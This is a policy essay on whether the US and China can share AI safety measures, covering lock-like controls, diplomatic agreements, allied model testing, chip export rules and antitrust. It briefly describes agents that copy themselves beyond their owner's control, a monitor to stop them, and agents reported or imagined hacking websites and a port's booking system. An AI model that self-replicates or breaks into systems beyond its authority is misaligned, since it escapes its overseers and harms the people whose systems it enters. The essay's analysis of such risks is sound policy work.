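Their ranking rests on expert judgement. They didn't measure how much any kind of cooperation improved a model, and they left the benefits of each area for later research. Verification and protocols rank as the least risky areas, but they may not be the most valuable.

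### An AI counterpart to the nuclear lock

Jason Matheny, who served on the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and later headed RAND, has suggested looking for a safety technology for AI that the United States would want its rivals to have, as it did with the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In its 2021 final report, the commission urged Washington to seek Russian and Chinese commitments that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also suggested automated "tripwires" to keep military AI systems from escalating a conflict by themselves. These would be similar to a lock, but the commission described what they should do more than how they would work.

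A PAL is built into the bomb, so a thief who steals the bomb takes the lock with it. But an AI model is a file, and a thief who copies it can run it without the program meant to control it. An AI lock therefore has to protect the file or control what the model can reach, such as a weapon or a network.

| Possible lock | What it would prevent | What a donor would need to know to fit it |
|---|---|---|
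| Encrypted weights that two officials must unlock together | Theft or secret use of the model | Almost nothing about the model |
| A switch that blocks an attack until a person approves it | An attack that nobody ordered | How the weapon receives its orders |
| A fence that turns a drone back at a set line | Accidental entry into disputed waters | How the drone steers and finds its position |
| A monitor that stops an agent from copying itself | An agent spreading beyond its owner's control | How the agent works and which systems it can reach |

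Weight encryption would be the easiest to share, since a donor could publish the method and let a rival write its own code. However, the donor's spies would then find it harder to steal or examine the rival's models.

In an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding, who has studied nuclear safety sharing, gave the example of a military drone that strays into contested waters through an accident or a hack. A geofence can prevent this only if the drone knows its own position. A drone that has lost its satellite signals and drifted 1.8 kilometres could cross the boundary while its software still placed it well inside. To fix that, a donor that meant to share only safety assistance would have to improve the drone's navigation, which it wanted to avoid sharing.

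The self-copying monitor would need the most contact. Its designers would have to know what the agent normally does to avoid interrupting harmless work, and update the monitor whenever the agent changed. Ding told Wang that American and Chinese scientists should build working relations now, so that they are ready if AI becomes much more powerful and governments suddenly want to cooperate. That is sensible if such relations take years to build, but it means accepting the risks of contact before anyone knows what the two sides will share.

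### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed in September 2026 with what China's commerce ministry called the two governments' first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue was part of trade negotiations led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng.

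Before that month's summit in Washington, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described the mistrust around the idea, including accusations of AI theft. Xi and President Donald Trump then agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced another round for November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

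Neither government has publicly defined an "incident", and the White House fact sheet left this open, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, which shows why a channel is needed. If something similar happened between the United States and China, it is unclear how either could assure the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack, according to Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

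Suppose an American company's agent breaks into the booking system of a Chinese port. To avoid a crisis, American officials need to tell Beijing when it happened, which computers the agent used and whether the company has stopped it. None of this reveals how the model works. But the port's engineers also need to know how the agent got in, so they can close the hole before another agent uses it. If American ports run the same booking software, that explanation also shows how to attack them. The officials could reasonably wait until American ports had fixed the hole, but that would leave the Chinese port exposed for longer.

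In November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging only procedures, such as who must approve a release, would be close to sharing what Bucknall and colleagues call a protocol. Sharing the tests themselves, which are evaluations, would carry more risk.

Bessent said after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should be involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported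 that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), was more general, saying that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them. The US and China set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that progress on a separate memorandum to prevent military accidents had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

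So far, the two governments have publicly agreed to share views, warnings and perhaps testing practices. They have announced no exchange of models, code or safety tools. The United States did roughly the same with the Soviet Union in 1962, when it shared the idea of a lock but no hardware.

Scientists share much more than governments do. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, though most of the American papers had no foreign co-author.

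### What allies share

Allies give each other much more access to the technology. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, including its hacking and biology skills. The testers could prompt the model and compare results, while OpenAI kept the weights and training methods. An international network of such institutes, founded that year without China, ran a joint testing trial using software that Britain and Singapore had each developed. The trial used a Meta model whose weights were already public, so the institutes shared testing methods more than access to a model.

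An institute can sometimes test a rival's model without an agreement. In 2025 the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made available for anyone to download.

Military allies have gone further. In April 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States ran a joint trial of drones and ground vehicles that used AI to find and track military targets. The British government reported that the three countries had exchanged AI models and retrained them in flight. Testing a model together helps allies find out when it fails, but these allies also wanted each other's models to find more targets, so they had little reason to separate safety from capability.

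### Chip controls and safety research

While the two governments were discussing safety, Washington tightened its restrictions on the chips that train and run AI. Bessent said in November that the second-tier H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy, even with a licence. But Chinese companies could rent better chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this by requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

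According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The exemption depends on who runs the data centre rather than what the customer does there, and the reported terms include no exception for safety research. China's commerce ministry objected strongly and threatened countermeasures. Analysts told CNA that the new curbs would test a fragile improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

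A safety exception for chips would be hard to enforce. Suppose a Chinese university rents 1,000 chips for a month to test monitoring programs. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is about 10^24. The data centre's operator can count the operations, but can't easily tell whether the university is testing a monitor or training a model to break into networks. Russia stretched the nuclear suppliers' safety exception to cover reactor fuel, which has far fewer uses than a chip.

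A donor could instead run the university's experiments on its own computers and send back the results. The donor would see the code and could refuse to run anything suspicious. But the university would have to show its unpublished research to a rival government, and might well decline.

American export controls generally don't apply to published technology or software, or to research that universities intend to publish. An American laboratory can therefore post a safety method online for everyone, including Chinese laboratories. It may need a licence to explain an unpublished method privately, depending on the technology and the recipient.

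These controls come closest to exempting safety work by exempting published material, but that exemption applies equally to performance improvements. Publication also lets recipients inspect a method for backdoors before using it. But it can't be limited to responsible recipients, and it doesn't convey the tacit knowledge that Ding considers necessary for complex devices.

### When competing firms discuss safety

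American AI companies also have reasons to help one another with safety, since an accident at one could lead to public anger or new laws that affect them all. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Each company gave the other access to its models with some safeguards relaxed, but kept the weights and training methods to itself.

Antitrust law became a bigger concern in September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety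 talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge an exchange of technical information by its effect on competition, but they are much harsher on competitors who agree to limit what they sell. For example, two companies that agree not to release a stronger model before June deprive customers of a product they could have bought, while one company warning another about a trick that gets chatbots to explain bomb-making takes nothing away from customers.

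A good motive may not make such a promise legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court wouldn't accept that competition itself was the danger. Firms can also use safety projects to hide collusion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them, and the companies settled.

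The subscribers still have to show that the companies made an agreement. Public speeches in favour of the same policy are weak evidence, because each leader could have had their own reasons. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to regulate them. Altman's position therefore looks right for test results and incident reports, where guidance would probably reassure the lawyers. Amodei's request makes more sense for anything that resembles a joint pause, because a company could join one more safely if Congress or a regulator ordered it.

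Antitrust law and export controls restrict nearly opposite kinds of cooperation. Competing firms can usually share a training method that makes models both safer and more capable, because customers get better products, but that method is the worst kind of help to give a rival state. A mutual promise to delay a stronger model carries the most antitrust risk for competing firms, even though the same promise between rival states transfers no technology.

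### Whether to help a rival

American officials who oppose deeper cooperation want to preserve their country's lead. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, supports dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. A rival could also accept safety help, become more capable and keep its promises only while doing so benefited it.

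Supporters answer that accidents cross borders and that talking is useful in itself. Former US officials argued in July that safety talks would show Washington where China was advancing and where it was vulnerable (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument, now published, also gives Chinese officials a reason to disclose less in the talks.

The harder disagreement is about how a rival would respond to safer AI. Suppose the rival runs 10,000 agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious cross-border accident in a year, so the expected number of accidents is one a year. A donor then shares a technique that halves the risk from each agent. If the rival still runs 10,000 agents, the expected number falls to 0.5 a year. If the technique makes it confident enough to run 30,000, the expected number rises to 1.5, and the rival also gets three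 times as much work done.

But if the rival would run 30,000 agents anyway, withholding the technique would mean three accidents a year instead of 1.5. The case for sharing is therefore strongest when something other than fear of accidents, such as a shortage of chips, limits how much AI the rival uses. If American chip controls keep a rival from running many more agents, they also make it safer to share safety techniques for the agents it already has.
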